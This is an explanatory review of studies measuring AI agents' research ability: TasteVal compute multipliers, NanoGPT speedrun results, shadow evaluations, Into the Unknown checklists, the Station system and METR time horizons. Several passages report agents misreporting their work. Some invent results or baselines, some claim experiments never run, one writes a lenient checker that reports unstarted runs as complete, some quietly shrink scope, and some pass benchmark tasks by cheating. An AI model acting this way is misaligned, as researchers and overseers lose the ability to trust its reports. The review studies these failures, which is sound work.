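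The Coder can't make these decisions for the Researcher. If a description leaves out something important, another model rejects it before the Coder begins, or the Coder reports what is missing. Reports contain results but no explanations or advice. The Researcher sees scores on a validation set, while its final result comes from a hidden test set.

Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours in total. Twenty-four experts took part, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand and weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Each of the 20 models had six runs per task.

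### Working out the compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, the expert's GPU-hours to reach a score divided by the model's. The two runs usually end with different scores, so the comparison uses the lower final score. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 GPU-hours, and the model passes 1.0 after 20 GPU-hours and ends at 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2x, and would be the same if the model had made no progress after the first 20 GPU-hours.

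If the model does worse than the expert, its multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the model's final score, divided by the time the model used. For example, if the model uses all 40 hours to reach 0.6 and the expert reached 0.6 after 4 hours, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1x.

The overall multiplier is the geometric mean across tasks, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another give 1x overall. Direct comparison with the experts works poorly for models that are much weaker or stronger than they are, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results into multiples of the expert standard. The figure for Opus 5.5 depends partly on this conversion.

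| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
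| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Among the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts. The intervals are wide mostly because a model's multipliers on two tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more. The 2.3x figure is therefore a poor predictor of how well Opus 5.5 would do on any particular problem.

A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the GPU and all the other agents. An expert's run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much, and most of that was salary. Someone with the expert's budget could run Opus 5.5 many times and keep the best result.

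### Fast growth on one measure and slow growth on the other

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months from GPT-4 in 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Both results can be true because scores rise slowly near the end of a run. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 24%, from 0.92 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier almost quadrupled. If an expert needs the last 20 of 40 hours to go from 0.9 to 1.0, a model that finishes at 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.5x and one that finishes at 1.0 gets 1x, so an 11% higher score doubles the measured taste.

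If a laboratory is short of GPUs and the target is achievable, reaching it in half the time is valuable. If the laboratory wants a better result than its experts can produce, the final scores matter more, and Opus 5.5 is 14% ahead on those.

The recent trend covers less than a year, and its starting point is uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis on resampled data, the trend began in December 2025 in 48% of cases and mostly at nearby releases in the rest. But the typical estimate of the rate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they left out the two newest models, compared every model directly with the experts, or changed how they converted between reference models. When they shortened the budget after the fact, Opus 5.5's multiplier was between 2.0 and 2.4 for any budget of at least 10 hours.

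### How models and experts used their hours

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24. The checks rejected between five and six of the experts' proposals per run, mostly because a description was incomplete. Rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts got used to the system, so they probably had little effect on the result.

In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts handled random variation more carefully than Fable 5.1 did. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while experts usually tested one change at a time. Experts cancelled about five experiments per run, but Fable 5.1 seldom cancelled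 an experiment because the idea looked bad.

The models compensated by thinking more. Opus 5 scored 0.58x at low reasoning effort, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at maximum. The team also tried a scaffold that made Opus 5 write at least 200,000 tokens before it could wait for an experiment to finish. With this scaffold, it often made numerical predictions of results and wrote down in advance when it would stop a run. The scaffold raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.38 on six tasks, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement. Total cost rose by 53%.

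Models have also become better at predicting results on these tasks. The team asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, given the earlier results in the same run. Always predicting the previous score gives an average error of 0.61 times the run's typical change in score. Random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21, and the best models' average error is about halfway between the two.

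Most of the stronger runs combined several known methods, and most of the weaker ones tuned a known recipe. Claude Fable 5 assigned these labels to 540 of the models' final submissions after searching the literature. Some submissions changed the structure of a known method, but none contained a component that was missing from the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined known methods, so a lack of invention doesn't distinguish agents from experts on problems like these. The count of three in 252 had no such human comparison.

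### How far the TasteVal result goes

Using a separate Coder doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80x, compared with 0.84x in the main test. It did about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often, and was slightly more likely to pursue improvements that were only noise.

Cheating is also an unlikely explanation. An auditing agent looked for scores obtained by breaking the rules, such as by training on the validation set, and people checked the cases it found. The agent flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Astra or Opus 5 at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, but Opus 5.5 still reached 2.25x when every model was scored on the other seven.

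The test compares the best of at least two expert attempts with each model's average over six runs, which favours the experts. But the experts couldn't use AI to plan, and many researchers now would, so the test doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 working alone would beat an expert who uses it.

The larger doubts concern the tasks. Each came with a stated problem, a single score to improve, and a scoring program that usually ran in under ten minutes. To test how much the score helped, the team hid it and the validation data on four tasks. The Researcher was told only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never attempted this version, so the figures probably understate how the agents compare with people. Still, scores seem to fall by about half when an agent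 has to build its own measure of progress. Agents have failed outright on open research questions, which have no score at all.

The tasks also ran on one GPU, one experiment at a time. A large laboratory runs many experiments in parallel, and its most important results may take weeks. A 2x compute multiplier means the work takes half the time on the same machine, but it wouldn't necessarily let a laboratory do the same work with half as many machines.

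Keeping the tasks private keeps them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they resemble work at a frontier laboratory. Jaffe and Sherburn, who wrote the tasks themselves, rated them 7.5 out of 16 on METR's messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for METR's earlier tasks. They note that the features the tasks still lack are among the most important in real research.

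These doubts matter for forecasts of how fast AI research will speed up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into one such forecast, the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which better taste alone is enough for progress to keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose a worthwhile problem improves as fast as the ability to design experiments for a given problem, and TasteVal provides no evidence on that.

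TasteVal has limits, but it is stronger evidence about judgment than a ranking of proposals. In rTaste, agents ranked their experiments little better than chance, but they had no results of their own to learn from. In TasteVal, the Researcher chose about two dozen experiments in sequence, saw each result, and reached the experts' score with less compute.

### Whether the gains add up

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue that even if an agent can do a week of an expert's work in a day, running it for a month won't yield half a year of progress. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, so running it again or buying a second one doesn't get the apples at the top.

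In their model, a share λ of the possible improvements is within the agent's reach, and a person can find any of them. The share that remains after spending *x_H* on people and *x_A* on agents is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where *r_H* and *r_A* are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it can't reduce the second.

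Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements and an agent can find 30 of them. If one run finds 80% of those 30, it makes 24 improvements. A second run finds 80% of the remaining 6, or about 5. Further runs can't bring the total above 30. A laboratory should therefore use the agent first, while each run still finds many improvements, and then return to human researchers until a better model arrives.

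Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about one week of professional work, and that a second run wouldn't add another week. The number is very rough. Elsewhere in their note, they put it at around a month, and call that figure a very loose reading of the evidence. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, quotes the one-week estimate to support the view that research taste is still the main bottleneck.

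The best evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of error as fast as possible. In *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the deepest human contributions, an optimiser called Muon, reduced training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements made with AI, which used faster library code and combined two GPU operations, saved about 1.2% and 0.9%.

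To measure expenditure horizons, METR gave several models more than $10,000 each to improve a recent record. It estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two experienced contributors, who needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, and an agent with a $3,000 horizon has saved only about 20 hours of an expert's time. The Decoder compares these horizons with METR's estimate of $250,000 for all the human effort on the problem.

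METR's agents used their GPUs inefficiently, and experiments made up most of the cost. Cheaper experiments would probably not have improved the results much, though, because the gains had largely stopped by the end. Small improvements can add up within a run. In Karpathy's own use of AutoResearch, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

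TasteVal's results are more favourable to newer models. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the best models with more time. This may differ from METR's result because the newest model METR tested was Opus 4.8. The tasks may also explain the difference, since nobody had optimised TasteVal's starting programs before and plenty of easy improvements were left, while the NanoGPT contestants had been making such improvements for two years.

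In the apple-picking analogy, each new language model can reach higher, so its gains add to those of earlier models. Because new models come out every month or two, progress might look continuous even if each one soon stops finding improvements. One way to measure this limit would be to give Opus 5.5 its own best TasteVal solution and another 40 GPU-hours, then give an expert the same solution and budget.

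## Tests on open research questions

When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four TasteVal tasks, Opus 5 did about half as well, but a program could still grade its final result. With an open research question, someone has to read and judge the work, so the outcome depends heavily on who the judges are and what they see.

### Peer review and automated reviewers

Peer review, the usual way researchers judge each other's papers, is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of those the first accepted.

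Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits twenty of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. The papers can cost little to produce. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three programming agents write 117 papers at about $9 per paper.

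Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics in computer science, such as compilers and computer vision, and chose its own questions. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the finished paper, gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10 and human submissions to ICLR 2025 an average of 5.42. These scores are weak evidence that the agent wrote papers as good as people's, because the tool hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones. It scored the papers that ICLR had accepted only 0.25 points above the ones ICLR had rejected, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart.

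Three agents then reviewed every paper again with access to the code, logs and results, and the researchers checked each paper by hand.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
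| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Codex planned about half as many, which left its papers with little evidence, but it was mostly honest about its experiments and often called its papers pilot studies. Zhang and colleagues judge that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference.

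The second set of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions, so access to the code doesn't explain all of the drop. Nobody reviewed human-written papers in the same way, and some of those would probably lose points too. The contradictions between papers and results are stronger evidence because people confirmed them. When Codex repeated the GPU-dependent topics on faster GPUs, its score from reviewers who had the code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

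### Grading by people who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues use judges who are harder to impress because they have already spent months on the problem. In this "shadow evaluation", researchers with a strong, unpublished paper write down its main question without hinting at their approach. An agent then works on the question for several days. It can search the web, but the researchers' findings aren't there or in its training data. The researchers grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

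Two groups with papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 took part:

- *Personas.* The question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The agent also had to test whether a trait affects behaviour it hadn't trained for.
- *TabPFN.* TabPFN belongs to a family of models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they received. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, and that works because of something specific to these models.

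Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 of credit for the model, separate credit for GPUs, and 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24. An agent could check its remaining time and money at any point. It could also get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside tools, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

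| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote literature reviews that impressed the researchers. People stepped in mainly to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The coauthors' predictions about grades were more accurate, with a median forecast of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

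The reviewers objected mostly to the choice of experiments and the conclusions. The TabPFN agent had tested several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a better alarm than existing methods, and concluded that no such signal could. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He agreed, based on his own work, that those particular signals don't help, so the agent's results were probably right even though its conclusion didn't follow from them.

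The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the agent's paper, pointed out that this could be circular, because a model might pick up the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way.

Both reviewers found something of interest. The Personas agent showed that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it behave badly in general. The TabPFN agent's alternative alarm, which uses only the model's outputs, beat two published methods on artificially altered data, but it did much worse on real changes, and Nguyen considered it a copy of earlier work.

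### How the agents reached a dead end

In earlier trial runs, agents had committed to an approach too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues barred the Personas agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. The agent planned to explore three methods over 42 hours, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having tested only one and seen some basic positive results.

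The agent aimed to show that changing a trait also changes behaviour it hadn't trained for. An early test found no such effect, and the agent dropped this goal within the first ten hours. It then used much more computing power to confirm the negative result on models of several sizes. A reviewing subagent gave the agent's first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the subagent had requested. A later test compared the agent's method with a rival on equal terms and overturned the paper's main claim. After the team extended the deadline, the agent made one nine-hour attempt at a new method, which failed. It then stopped, having spent just over a third of its credit for the model.

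The TabPFN agent behaved similarly. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them in the first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper about the negative result and revised it through ten rounds of review, all of which ended in a weak reject. It finished with 59% of its credit unspent.

Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and dropped ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. Such tests are too weak to justify dropping an idea, as the pilot example showed. As a result, each agent ended up with one of its least interesting hypotheses.

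In 15 rounds across the two runs, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed these serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. When a review criticised the basic design, the agents usually narrowed their claims or added caveats. They also relied too much on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

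Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could use such reviews to train agents, since the reviews were better than the papers. But they caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

The agents backtracked on details, for example by rerunning experiments and correcting statistics, but neither restarted the whole project. Each could have done so by giving the question to a new subagent with no information about the failed attempts. The instructions may have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A paper about a negative result was therefore the easiest way to finish.

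The unused money is harder to explain. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text about people. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it may act as if the deadline were close.

### A second model and the objections

To test whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. If this agent stopped early, a program restarted it with a new review of its paper.

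GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began larger tests of its best candidate. It found and used a dataset with real changes, while the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small, and it also ended with a negative result and no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that it failed in much the same way as the Opus agent, but this is their own judgment, as they report no grade from the TabPFN researchers for this run.

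More reasoning seems to help. In trial runs without the extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and finished within a few days, and the team didn't think the resulting papers were worth sending to the experts. Changing the scaffold helped less. After the trial runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve it, and the model made sweeping changes based on a single example.

Several features of the study limit what it can show:

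- It covers two questions and five runs, including the trials, so it can't give a failure rate.
- The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred solutions, and are coauthors of the study. Independent experts might have given somewhat higher grades, though probably not high enough for acceptance.
- The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the Personas run, and each one cost the agent some of its context. Eleven of the twelve coauthors had said beforehand that a better scaffold would or might rescue a failed run.
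- No person attempted either question in six days. The original researchers took months and used far more GPU time, though they did set the agents' GPU budgets and thought them sufficient.
- Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. They acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs, and have released the reviews and some of the logs for others to check.

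The lack of a human comparison seems the most serious limitation, because a good researcher with six days might also have produced a rejected paper. But this limitation wouldn't explain why the agents left so much of their budgets unused.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who conceived the study, say they want to repeat such evaluations regularly and include people who disagree with them.

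They also explain why a weakness in one part of research could matter so much, using Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If half of a project is open-ended work that agents can't do, making the other half 100 times faster only about doubles the overall speed. Kapoor and Narayanan don't know whether rapid AI progress depends on such open-ended work.

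### Fifteen questions from scientists

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more questions. Ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. One follow-up was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of these studies. Each study needs only computation, so an agent can do the whole project in code.

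Each scientist also listed what a successful paper would have to establish. The team turned these lists into detailed checklists, which the agents could read in full before they started. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents had to work out for themselves what would count as a good enough answer. The agents in this test also got the original paper, its code and data, and computing resources chosen with the scientist's advice, and they had no time limit. If an agent stopped, a program restarted it to review its work, up to five times or until it judged the paper complete.

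GPT-6 Astra graded each submission against two checklists. One covers research direction, including the scientist's success conditions and the required files. The other covers integrity, for example whether the numbers in the paper match the logs.

| | Direction items passed | Integrity items passed | Papers passing every integrity item | Papers meeting at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
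| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 98% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 90% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 89% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71% | 67% | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 60% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Three open models | 44–53% | 54–65% | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

None of the 135 papers met the very strict standard for validity, which required passing every item on both lists. In 128 papers the required files or records were inadequate, which could mean a missing training log or a plan without a timestamp, and 83 papers missed a scientific target. The zero pass rate therefore makes the science look worse than it was, and the percentages are a better guide to progress between models.

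The integrity failures are more worrying. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 some reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. Every Opus 4.8 submission failed at least one integrity item, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the same model had misrepresented its results. The standards differed, since the checklist also counts careless mismatches. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to check its subagents' work, which caught five false reports.

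Astra's own scores should be treated with some caution because Astra was also the judge. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists, who read anonymous papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. On the wider question of scientific quality, it agreed with 64% of the criticisms that its checklists covered. The comparison included none of Astra's own papers, and because it used criticisms, it provides little evidence of whether Astra would recognise a success.

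Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. They found three habits, and some runs showed more than one:

- In 58 runs, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a method at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a checker that used the program's schedule instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.
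- In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote this down instead of trying something else. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method needed too much data and did worse than the baseline on three new materials, then wrote the paper anyway.
- In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

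GPT-5.6 Sol's response resembles the caveats in the shadow evaluations, though here the scientist had stated the targets in advance. The agents still stopped before meeting them. They had no time limit, and the 135 submissions took about 14 hours each on average.

Longer runs didn't score higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically worked for 19.5 hours and passed 52% of the direction items, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically worked for 2.9 hours and passed 75%. To compare runs more carefully, Lee and colleagues used Somers' D, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the longer of two runs usually scores higher and negative if it usually scores lower.

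| Comparison | Somers' D for direction items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different agents on the same question | −0.32 | −0.45 to −0.19 |
| The same agent on different questions | −0.06 | −0.26 to 0.14 |

The negative figure mostly reflects that the weaker agents were also slower. The figure for the same agent is close to zero, but harder questions may take longer and get lower scores, which could hide a benefit from extra time. Measuring that benefit would require stopping the same agent on the same question after different lengths of time.

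### Making agents stay with a question

If agents give up on good ideas too soon, a scaffold could make them persist. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tries this with Station, a simulated research community. Six agents (three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5) choose their own directions, run experiments, write to each other and publish papers in a shared archive. A run lasts 300 rounds, and each agent acts once per round.

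Du and Chung added two ways to discourage short-sighted search:

- *A Supervisor.* One agent stops doing research and supervises the others. Each of them submits a proposal and must stay with it for at least 60 rounds. The Supervisor rejects almost every request to switch, and tells agents whose experiments have failed to find the fault or try another version. It may not suggest topics.
- *Meta Reflection.* Every 50 rounds, each agent pauses and GPT-5.5 reviews its work in the role of an outside expert, using a prompt drawn at random from a set. One prompt asks for a 60-round plan with milestones and a response to likely failures. Another asks whether the agent is stuck making small changes to one method, and a third asks whether it switches direction too quickly or too slowly.

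The main test used the research questions from three papers that ICLR had selected for talks. The systems received materials such as trained models, but not the papers' findings, and had no web access. The researchers divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 smaller discoveries, and GPT-5.5 checked how many of them appeared in Station's final report with evidence. For comparison, the researchers also ran Codex with several agents, and AI Scientist-v2, a later version of The AI Scientist, with three different models. All systems had the same total experiment time.

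| Question | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI system trained on a box-pushing game make plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks store information over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

These differences are large. To check the automatic grades, one of the box-pushing paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grades on 64 of 66 points.

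Station also did better on findings that depend on earlier ones. In the box-pushing question, the other systems mostly detected information inside the network about future moves. Station's agents sometimes also altered that information and showed that this changed the network's plan. One agent first studied how the network represents walls, which had little to do with planning. After a Meta Reflection, it applied the same method to the boxes and found how their positions affect the plan.

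Two further questions had no target paper. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model passes a preference, such as a liking for cats, to a student model through training data that consist only of numbers. Station's agents found that the preference transfers best when training can change the student moderately, and less well when training can change it more. Other researchers independently reported the same pattern in a paper published after the agents' training data ended. The agents also found that training only the student's early layers restores the transfer where it had failed. Du and Chung believe this second finding is new, and they confirmed it with other preferences.

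The other question was about models that describe images and sometimes report things that aren't there. The agents halved the output of one component in each of the last two layers, which raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. Du and Chung then confirmed the improvement on a larger test and with other models. The finding also closely matches a result that human researchers reached independently. These findings are real contributions, and the models that produced them are no newer than the one that failed both shadow evaluations.

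It is less clear how much the prompts contributed. When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, Station's score on the box-pushing question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, which was still three times the next-best system's score. So most of Station's lead on that question must come from something else, perhaps several different models working independently. The comparison covers three runs of each version on one question, and it can't separate the Supervisor's effect from that of the prompts. An ordinary agent lasts at most 150 rounds, so it answers no more than about three prompts and may never get the one on planning.

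With both mechanisms in place, the agents stayed with a direction for 67 rounds on average instead of 55.5. Some of this increase follows from the rule that they must stay for 60 rounds. The rule may have worked better than the writing ban in the Personas run because another agent enforced the rule throughout.

Recovering known findings is also an easier standard than writing an acceptable paper. The checklist gives credit for each correct finding but doesn't penalize false or trivial ones. The models may have read some of the target papers during training. The box-pushing paper, for example, came out in 2025, and Chung is one of its authors. Memory alone can't explain Station's lead, because the other systems used the same models and recovered far less.

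Station's agents still often chose poor questions. An author of the box-pushing paper rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. On the question about recurrent networks, the agents often tried to raise a score by improving the networks' memory, and paid less attention to how the networks store and forget information. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

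## Task length and autonomy as measured by evaluators and reported by laboratories

Longer runs in those tests didn't produce better papers, so running time is a poor guide to what an agent can do. METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of agents' progress, is based instead on how long each task takes a skilled person. Laboratories have begun to publish figures on the share of their own research that agents do, and some of those figures indicate much less ability than the time horizons do.

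### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and it times them. The task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, but METR uses an estimate when it has no reliable times. All the tasks have fixed goals and clear instructions.

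An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so going from 1 hour to 2 counts for as much as going from 8 to 16. One way to write the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

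where *t* is the task's length in human time, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50% whatever *b* is. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%. If *b* is 1, that length is a quarter of *H*, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

Agents sometimes pass a task by cheating. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords as well as by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the score. Their decision can move the result a lot. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and a fifth of those passes are cheats. With *b* at 1 and no other data, the three ways of treating the cheats give these horizons:

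| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | 24 hours |
| Leave them out | 55% | 19 hours |
| Count them as failures | 48% | 15 hours |

The numbers are invented. The problem is worst for the strongest models because they pass most of the tasks, so their estimates depend heavily on a few long ones.

### Human time and running time

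A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long an agent can run. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours on an office messaging app like Slack. The best 50% horizons at the time were around 5 or 6 hours.

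An agent also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. By the same reasoning, two hundred independent tuning runs on a sparse-attention model would count as a short task, while a series of experiments in which each depends on the last would count as a long one.

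The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in 2 hours. Someone who knows the code might need far less time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites estimates that the difference could be up to tenfold.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal anything of substance about real work. He quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. Two of these differences matter particularly for research: few of the tasks require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and few punish a single mistake. A researcher with 900 GPU-hours left has to use them efficiently, and one badly chosen run can exhaust them.

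METR concedes much of this. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do. But it also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the time horizons themselves differed greatly. Witkin's conclusion therefore goes too far. The trend is informative about well-specified work, but a time horizon measured on one kind of task shouldn't be applied to another.

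### Values, doubling times and the ceiling

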